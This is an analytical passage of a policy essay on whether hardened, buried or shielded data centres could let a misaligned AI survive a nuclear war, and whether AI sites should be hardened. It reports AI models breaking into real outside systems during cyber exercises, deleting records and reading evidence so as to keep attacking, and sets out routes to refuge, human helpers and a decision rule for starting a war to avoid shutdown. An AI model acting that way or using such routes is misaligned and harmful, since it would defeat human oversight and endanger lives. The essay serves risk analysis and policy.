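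Militaries have a good reason to put AI models in hardened sites. A commander who comes to rely on a model for sorting warnings or planning will want it to keep working during an attack, which is what hardened sites are built for. This route would satisfy the first three conditions without any scheming by the AI, because staff would install the chips, load the weights and test the power supply on orders.

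A model that answers questions still has limited control over the machine it runs on. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil has no programming interface, cannot work inside an email inbox and does not let the official build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). But the War Department counts hundreds of thousands of agents on the same platform. Perhaps users have different permissions, or the department counts very simple agents. Even less is public about permissions on the classified systems. Senator Warren's office (2026) raised the question of disclosure in a July letter to the Pentagon about the contracts.

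The switch away from Anthropic shows that the armed forces can remove a model they no longer want, although doing so took months. Michael thinks relying on a single model is a mistake and wants several. Having more suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on each model, but raises the chance that at least one is misaligned.

### The break-ins of 2026

The best evidence on intrusion comes from accidents during safety tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real computer systems belonging to outsiders. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises, built by one contractor, that gave the model a fictional target and secret information to find. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

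| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
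| Internal research model | broke into unrelated outside accounts | first decided it was on a replica of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | only a preliminary assessment so far |

In each run, a single copy of a model worked actively for about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after further study it concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model continued to attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did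 so about 30% of the time.

These results make it hard to dismiss intrusion as a way for an AI to gain more computers. But the models had been told to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between copies and no goal beyond the exercise. An AI looking for a refuge would need to do all of this without being told to, and then keep its access for months.

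The time it took to find the incidents is more worrying. The Opus 4.6 break-in happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Seven months would be long enough to rent a server hall, and Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. After finding the break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, although Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan had flagged. The company has also agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluator METR.

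Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

### Separate networks and physical custody

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. The outside systems that Mythos 5 reached were open to anyone online, and 15 of them installed software from a public source. A classified military network has no ordinary connection to that source.

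Some computers are better isolated than others, however. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Test environments usually rely on software barriers between computers that share a building and a network. Armed forces isolate their systems more strictly, using separate cables and computers, encrypting the links between sites and controlling what staff carry in. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, but it had no barrier to cross because the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

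Even physically separated networks have been breached. In 2008 malicious software spread from a flash drive into classified US military networks, and the Pentagon spent more than a year removing it. Every working network has to import updates, data and new programs, and a commercial AI model is one such import. Barriers against break-ins don't stop a misaligned AI that the armed forces have already installed, so authorised deployment is the more plausible way for one to get into a military site.

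Hardened computers may still be connected to a network. The US shielding standard is written for command and communications facilities, which have little use without a network, and its rules for fibre are meant to let data keep crossing the shield. Cheyenne Mountain sends processed warnings to Peterson Space Force Base over such a link. An intruder elsewhere on the same military network might therefore reach a hardened computer without entering the facility.

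Physical custody is a further obstacle, because nobody can bring a 168 kg server into a command post unnoticed. An AI would have to use accelerators already there, taking them from whoever was using them. A server and its cooling draw about 17 kilowatts, which would be easy to miss in a 10-megawatt facility but would nearly double the load of a launch centre with 20 kilowatts of electronics.

Commercial bunkers are easier for an AI to access because they serve many customers over many network connections. But most have only rock for protection, or shielding that nobody has publicly tested. So the sites an AI could reach most easily are mostly those least likely to survive a nearby attack, although many would survive if no weapon fell close by.

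### Human helpers

A person with access could help a misaligned AI get round most of these barriers, either knowingly or in the belief that they were serving their employer. The most useful helper might be an officer who orders staff to keep a trusted model running, since the AI would not need to persuade the officer.

According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, an AI would need the cooperation of specialists in many countries to keep the world's chip supply going, and this would be much harder to obtain than the cooperation of a few selected people. A hardened site needs only a few people, such as the two who staff a launch centre. Helpers could therefore plausibly give an AI a refuge for months, but not new accelerators.

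Armed forces vet the people who run their hardened computers and watch them at work. They also require two people for sensitive tasks, so an AI would often need more than one corrupt or deceived helper, and it would have to find them without alerting their colleagues. At a private site, by contrast, one owner may have the authority to decide everything.

### Renting or building a site beforehand

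The simplest route may be legal. Operators of underground data centres rent space to businesses, and several companies sell shielded rooms. A company acting for an AI, with or without its staff's knowledge, could install its own servers and load the AI's weights onto them. The staff would have no reason to switch them off.

Cost would not stop a well-funded buyer. At the prices Caruso gave Congress, shielding a 1,000-square-foot room would cost about $180,000 to $360,000, though small rooms probably cost more per square foot. The accelerators, power supply and fuel would cost extra.

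An AI might have trouble paying in its own name. During its break-in, Mythos 5 looked for ways to pay for a phone number, failed, and found a free service that let it continue without one. Leasing a data hall involves contracts, identity checks and much larger payments. An AI would therefore probably work through an existing company, whose staff could notice. Somani and colleagues want governments to track computing resources, partly to detect a loss of control early.

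Much of this is unnecessary for a model with public weights, because anyone can download it. A bank or a private bunker owner may already keep a copy underground for ordinary reasons. If the model turned out to be misaligned, no one would be able to list every place that already had a copy.

A rented site also need not be hardened, because an ordinary data centre in a country that no one attacks could survive without shielding, along with its staff and suppliers. The AI would have to guess where the war would spread, but it could base its guess on governments' deployments and exercises, since a government choosing targets cannot avoid revealing some of its priorities through them.

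### Getting through the attack

Whichever route the AI used, it would have to put its weights in place before the war. The time to send them is

t = 8S / b,

where S is the size of the files in bytes and b is the speed of the link in bits per second. The 1,560 gigabytes of Kimi K3 would take about 3.5 hours at a gigabit per second. Over a 10-megabit satellite link they would take two weeks. Very low-frequency radio, which command posts keep for emergencies, carries a few hundred bits a second. At 300, the transfer would take 1,300 years.

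The same bottleneck would separate surviving copies from each other. Vermeer examines whether governments could shut down the internet to stop a rogue AI, and cites an estimate that undersea cables carry more than 99% of intercontinental traffic. He expects satellites and private connections to survive an attempt to cut the network, but a nuclear war would be far more destructive than the measures he considers. Copies of the AI might be left in separate bunkers, unable to coordinate. An isolated copy could still run, but it would have no factories, weapons or sensors to direct.

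Requiring the computers to keep running is stricter than necessary. The AI loses nothing if a server crashes during the pulse and someone restarts it a month later, and weights on an unplugged drive would probably survive in a wide range of buildings. This makes survival easier, but the AI then depends on a person or a robot to connect the drive and turn on the power.

### Doing without human maintainers

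Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND studied this problem in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They began with the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI a conclusive threat to human survival, then looked for counterexamples in nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the four things they found an AI would need:

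- the objective of causing human extinction
- the ability to work with key physical systems through their computers
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail. He adds that someone could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

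The RAND team considered three ways an AI might bring about nuclear war. A government could put the AI in the chain of decisions, the AI could deceive leaders with false messages or manipulated technical data, or it could gain unauthorised control of nuclear weapons. In the team's analysis, none of these led to extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer expects that people are too numerous and widely spread for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone.

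The requirement to do without human maintainers comes from the team's focus on extinction. An AI trying to kill everyone would have to keep acting after society had collapsed. In the disease scenario, the team concluded that the infrastructure on which AI now depends "would almost certainly shut down". A nuclear war would leave survivors, perhaps including the crew sheltered alongside the computers. An AI that sought power and did not care whether people lived could keep some of them working. The RAND criteria are therefore too strict a test of whether an AI could survive a nuclear war, though they are a fair test of whether it could then kill the survivors.

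At a site with nobody there, the machinery would fail before the fuel ran out or the chips wore out. Diesel engines typically need an oil change after 250 to 500 hours of running. A one-megawatt load needs only one of Cheyenne Mountain's six generators at a time, so using them in turn for 500 hours each would give 3,000 hours, or about four months, while the fuel would last ten months. A leaking pipe or a clogged filter could stop the cooling much sooner.

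Robots could remove this limit if they were good enough. An article in the newsletter Understanding AI argued that few if any robots were agile enough to repair power lines or replace failing servers, and one reader replied that this would soon change. RAND has warned that combining advanced AI with robots could add to national security risks. Working in a bunker is easier than repairing a power line in a storm, because the bunker's owner can standardise the racks and leave room for a machine to move. Even so, a robot would have to swap servers, diagnose a noisy pump, clean up a coolant leak and repair itself.

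### Who could switch it off

A crew that can change the generator oil can also shut the AI down by opening a circuit breaker, closing a fuel valve or pulling out the drives. An empty site has nobody to shut the AI down or make repairs. To be maintained without being shut down, the AI needs capable robots or people who go on helping it.

People might keep helping the AI because they don't know that it is misaligned or that it had any part in starting the war. After an attack, a crew cut off from its commanders could also depend on the model for medical advice, repairs and fallout estimates, and would be reluctant to lose it. Anthropic's reasoning monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated, and a tired operator might have accepted it too.

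The crew at a military site has an advantage over Anthropic's monitor because the crew does not have to judge what the AI is thinking. A standing order to cut power to any system that acts outside its assigned task would be enough. Shutting down an AI in a private bunker would be harder for people outside, who would first have to find the bunker.

### Preparing first, or waiting

AI Impacts argues that an AI with goals spanning decades would destroy itself if it killed everyone in a world like today's. The electric grid needs people to run and repair it, and GPUs last about five to seven years. Replacing them depends on a supply chain with only a few key companies at each step, and much of the knowledge is in their engineers' heads. An AI could perhaps work all of this out alone, but it could not be sure it had succeeded without practice, and people could much more easily detect an AI making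 semiconductors than one hiding its intentions.

One reader objected that the argument never looks at the problem from the AI's side and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. There are some. The AI would not need a chip factory on the day of the attack, only good reason to expect one before its accelerators ran out. The failure rate that Meta's figures imply, 9% a year, would leave half of them working after 7.7 years. A hall that started with 470 would still have eight, enough for one server, after

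ln(470/8) / 0.09 = 45 years.

Chips wear out faster as they age, so the real time would be shorter, but it could still be long enough to build a simple industry. Demand for electricity would also collapse along with the human population, so power stations would need less fuel. These points weaken the claim about chips more than the claim about practice, because an AI that had never repaired a generator would have to repair one within months.

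Others expect the AI to build a robot workforce before it needs one. In an interview with Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that superintelligent systems would invest heavily in robotics once the physical world became their main limit, and that they could create a robot economy in months by converting car factories. An AI that expected this would have little reason to start a nuclear war early, since the war would destroy the factories, power stations and accelerators it stood to gain.

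It might still gamble if it expected its developers to replace it or shut it down soon. Let r be the chance that it could rebuild from the computers that survived a war, d the chance that people would stop it while it waited, and q the chance that it would succeed if they did not. An early war is the better bet only if

r > (1 − d) q.

With r at 5% and q at 50%, the AI would have to think it had more than a 90% chance of being stopped. If better-protected computers and robots raised r to 20%, the threshold would fall to 60%. These numbers are guesses, but they show why access to hardened computers could affect an AI's choice even if those computers held a tiny share of the world's accelerators.

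This reasoning assumes a patient AI that cares about its own survival. AI Impacts doubts that advanced AI will necessarily have long-term goals, and points out that people sometimes kill themselves along with others. The models in Anthropic's incidents pursued a narrow task and discounted the evidence of harm, which looks more like recklessness than long-range planning. An AI of that kind, placed in a warning or command system, could help start a nuclear war without having arranged to survive it.

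## Whether AI data centres should be hardened

Hardening an AI data centre could preserve services people would need after an attack, and could make rival governments less inclined to attack it. It could also weaken a misaligned AI's reason to avoid nuclear war, because more of the computers it runs on would survive. There is little direct evidence on the size of any of these effects.

### Services after an attack

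Many essential services already depend on a few sites. In October 2025 a fault at an Amazon data centre in northern Virginia caused more than 6.5 million website outages and disrupted banking, logistics and government work, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025). The cause appeared to be a software fault, which a metal shield would not have prevented, but a missile or an electromagnetic pulse could stop the same services for much longer. Governments at war also rely on commercial computing. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* notes that Ukraine's defence, economy and education ministries use software from the American company Palantir.

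*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND used to explore what officials would want in an AI crisis. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times in 2025, with 50 players in all, 17 of them current or former government officials. They played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

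The players wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. They favoured stronger cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military command systems, whoever the attacker was. These defences protect against hackers but not against blast or EMP. In every run, at least some players wanted AI development to continue through the attack because they expected to need AI for cyberdefence. That is an argument for protecting some AI computing too.

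But the players also looked for ways to attack the rogue AI, and their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using EMP weapons. A shielded data centre would withstand the pulse. Losing the EMP option may matter little, because Vermeer, who co-wrote the report on the exercise, thinks cutting the power would probably work better. But a hardened site with a month of fuel could also keep running through a power cut, unless someone entered the building and shut it down.

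The exercise records what informed people asked for in one invented crisis. It did not test whether the measures would work.

### Protection from conventional strikes

The case for physical protection is strongest for conventional war, since Iran has already hit several data centres. In the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* (2026), Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College explain that such sites attract attackers because they are large, expensive and immobile, they depend on local power and water, and one strike harms every organisation that uses them. Developers are also concentrating more computing at each site, with campuses of 11 gigawatts in Texas and 7.2 gigawatts in Montana.

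Vogt and Kollars expect distance and borders to protect most American and Chinese data centres from all but the most aggressive attacks. They want defence planners to prepare for sabotage, cyberattacks and missiles if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen campuses, but they do not specifically recommend hardened buildings. They suggest that China might want to seize the new data centres in southern Taiwan and perhaps keep them intact. Hardening would not prevent a seizure, and might leave more for China to capture.

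*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends spreading data centres out and treating them as critical infrastructure. The UAE is considering dispersal among other measures. Dispersal would help against drones, but it would also leave a misaligned AI with more sites that might survive a nuclear war, even if none were shielded.

### Dependence on people as a deterrent

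Some writers on AI risk think AI's dependence on human engineers is a safeguard worth keeping. They compare it with nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate. An AI that killed the engineers would destroy itself without anyone having to decide to retaliate, which would leave less room for misjudgement. These writers suggest delaying the handover of critical infrastructure to AI, securing the supply of chips and designing some data centres so they cannot run without people.

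Hardening undermines this safeguard if it lets computers run for months without outside help, because an AI that is more likely to recover from a war has less reason to avoid one.

One more shielded cluster might improve the AI's chances only slightly, because a lack of working accelerators would probably not be its main problem after a war. A hall with robots, spare parts and a lasting power supply would weaken the safeguard much more than shielding ordinary servers would.

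Dependence also deters only an AI that plans ahead and values its own continuation, or needs to survive to reach its goals. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, one of which is that the party to be deterred must respond to incentives. The list was written about governments, but this condition applies equally to an AI. An AI as reckless as the models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents might act without considering that it needs people to repair the generators.

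Even an AI that plans ahead could overestimate its ability to manage alone, or gamble because it expected its developers to shut it down. A patient AI could wait until robots had replaced the engineers, so dependence on human engineers delays the danger but does not remove it.

A weak deterrent could still matter a great deal. Suppose that hardening a country's AI clusters would save 100,000 lives in an attack that has a 1% chance of happening. The expected benefit is 1,000 lives. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, hardening would cancel the whole benefit by raising the chance of such a war by one in a million, since

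1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000.

Hardening would double the benefit if it lowered the chance of war by the same amount. The inputs are invented, but the results suggest that the effect on the risk of war matters more than the services saved. That effect depends on both how governments react to hardening and what an AI would do.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

One well-known strategy, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in 2025, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defended it later that year. A government would fear that a rival with sole control of a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could dominate it, or that the rival would lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. The government would therefore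 threaten to sabotage the rival's project before completion, and this threat would discourage the rival from attempting the project.

The sabotage would start small, so that the rival had a chance to back down. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists the possible attacks in order of severity:

- cyberattacks
- covert damage to cables, grid connections or buildings
- assassinations of leading researchers
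- conventional missile strikes
- tactical nuclear strikes
- high-altitude nuclear explosions that damage electronics across the country

A deeply buried cluster would withstand most conventional missiles, and a good shield would protect it from electromagnetic pulse. A rival whose cyberattacks failed would then have to accept the AI project or consider attacking it with nuclear weapons.

Delaney breaks the strategy into three claims, using China as the attacker and the United States as the target. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then delay the American work by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together these give

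0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 25%.

If hardening halved the chance that the United States would back down, the result would fall to about 13%. It would fall further if China expected its attacks to fail and so did not attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres produce too much heat to be easily built underground, and that protecting them would take time and money away from research. They add that hardening sites despite repeated warnings would confirm a government's hostile intentions, and warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic.

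The estimates for the UAE campus support their point about heat, but an owner who lost the surface coolers could restart once new ones arrived. Burial could therefore shorten the loss from years to months, possibly to less than the six months that Delaney requires.

Hardening a data centre could provoke an attack during construction. Strategic Command's partly underground headquarters took almost six years to build, and a rival watching a similar project could see when its chance to attack would end and might strike before then. Miles Brundage, in an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first, even on incomplete information, if it believed a rival's AI would soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent. If the rival were also hardening its data centres, that state would have another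 reason to strike before the work was finished.

Critics doubt that MAIM would work even against unprotected sites. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued that a government would lose about as much by halting its own project as by suffering the sabotage, so the threat might not deter it. MIRI expects that sabotage would only delay a project, since developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier saved copy. It notes that the Stuxnet malware, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

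Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM.

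Training a leading model currently takes a very large cluster, and there are far fewer of those than data centres. An attacker who only wanted to stop training might therefore need to hit a few dozen sites or fewer, rather than Mazarr's figure of hundreds. This makes the threat more credible now than he allows, but spreading training across more sites would weaken it even without hardening.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

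*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes nearly the opposite approach. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep the country's options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

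Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War, and Mazarr makes a similar argument. He holds that peace depended on each superpower being able to retaliate after a surprise attack, which gave the other little reason to launch one. MAIM instead keeps both sides ready to strike first. Mazarr proposes that governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they hide, disperse, defend and harden the sites in case the promises fail.

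The comparison with nuclear forces is imperfect because a data centre that survives an attack, unlike a nuclear-armed submarine, cannot retaliate. Hardening a data centre therefore deters mainly by making an attack less likely to succeed. MIRI notes that this kind of deterrence is often more stable than a threat of punishment, which favours Mazarr's approach once the hardened sites are finished.

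*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review of the Rideout paper, questions the paper's claim that the strategy is relatively cheap. It also warns that China might see hardened AI sites as preparation for a technological monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja raise a similar objection, but neither source offers evidence of how Chinese leaders would react. The reviewer's other main concern is that surviving may not be enough if a rival's AI improves itself too fast for anyone to catch up.

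Mazarr includes AI alignment and control in his plan but does not consider whether hardened AI sites, which protect whatever is running on their machines, could shelter a misaligned system. Hendrycks and Khoja count loss of control among the dangers that justify sabotage, which is an advantage of their approach on this issue. But sabotage would come too late if copies of the AI had already spread to other sites.

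### Intermediate policies

A government has options between hardening everything and leaving everything exposed. In this table, "inference" means a conclusion drawn from the evidence above rather than a published proposal.

| Policy | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|
| Harden and disperse AI sites | Mazarr; Delaney lists hardening as an option for those who prefer racing to MAIM |
| Build AI sites in remote places, so that sabotage kills fewer people | Delaney, as an option for those who prefer MAIM |
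| Prepare backups for finance, food and health care | players in the exercise that Smith and colleagues describe |
| Harden grids, hospitals and communications, but not large AI clusters | inference, for the exclusion of AI clusters |
| Install physical off-switches | some players in the same exercise, for robots and other networked machines; inference for data centres |
| Keep fuel under human control | inference |
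| Report and verify computing power | Brundage, in the Perry World House collection |
| Disclose hardened AI sites | inference |

Hardening essential services but not large AI clusters would preserve much of what people need. Hospital records and emergency dispatch can run on ordinary servers without accelerators. If 100 emergency centres each had one AI server, the servers would draw 1.7 megawatts in total and could run about 6,200 copies of a chat model. A full rack in each centre would draw 15 megawatts in total, two and a half times the middle estimate for all the accelerators in hardened sites today. Depending on its size, even a programme for emergency services could therefore add substantially to the computers a misaligned AI might use.

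A hardened grid would also supply any ordinary AI data centres that survived. People need the grid too much for this to justify leaving it exposed, but grid operators could fit switches that let staff disconnect AI sites by hand. RAND has argued more generally that a country could gain a strategic advantage from being able to manage damaging AI incidents.

Keeping power under human control would limit how long a hardened site could run by itself. Some players in Robot Insurgency wanted physical off-switches built into machines, because a compromised machine might not obey a software command. A data centre could have a manual, non-networked breaker on every power line. Its generators could draw from a small tank that someone had to refill each day by opening a valve. A one-megawatt hall burns about 6,000 litres of diesel a day, so with a tank of that size it would stop within a day of people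 leaving, even if a month's fuel were stored outside.

This would cost little and would keep the site useful as long as its crew survived. It would fail if the AI deceived the crew or had a robot that could turn the valve. It would also rule out running the site without staff, which would otherwise help it keep working through fallout. That is probably acceptable for a site meant to serve survivors, since the crew could shelter in the same building as the computers.

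Disclosure would show a government which sites needed such controls. Brundage points out that a few companies make most advanced AI chips and that large clusters are hard to hide, so inspectors could track them much as the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks nuclear material. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that industry and government build a "fully verifiable data center". A rule for hardened AI sites could go further and require each owner to report how many accelerators the site has, how much fuel it stores and who can shut it down.

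The owners would have to report in confidence, because attackers could use a public register to choose targets. Brundage warns that knowing where the hardware is does not establish who controls it. A single server drawing 17 kilowatts would be easy to leave off the register, and armed forces would probably exempt their own bunkers, which include some of the best-protected sites. Governments could exchange lists under a treaty, but each would then know which sites to target in the others' territory. Supporters of MAIM would welcome that, while Mazarr, who wants to conceal parts of the AI infrastructure, would probably object.
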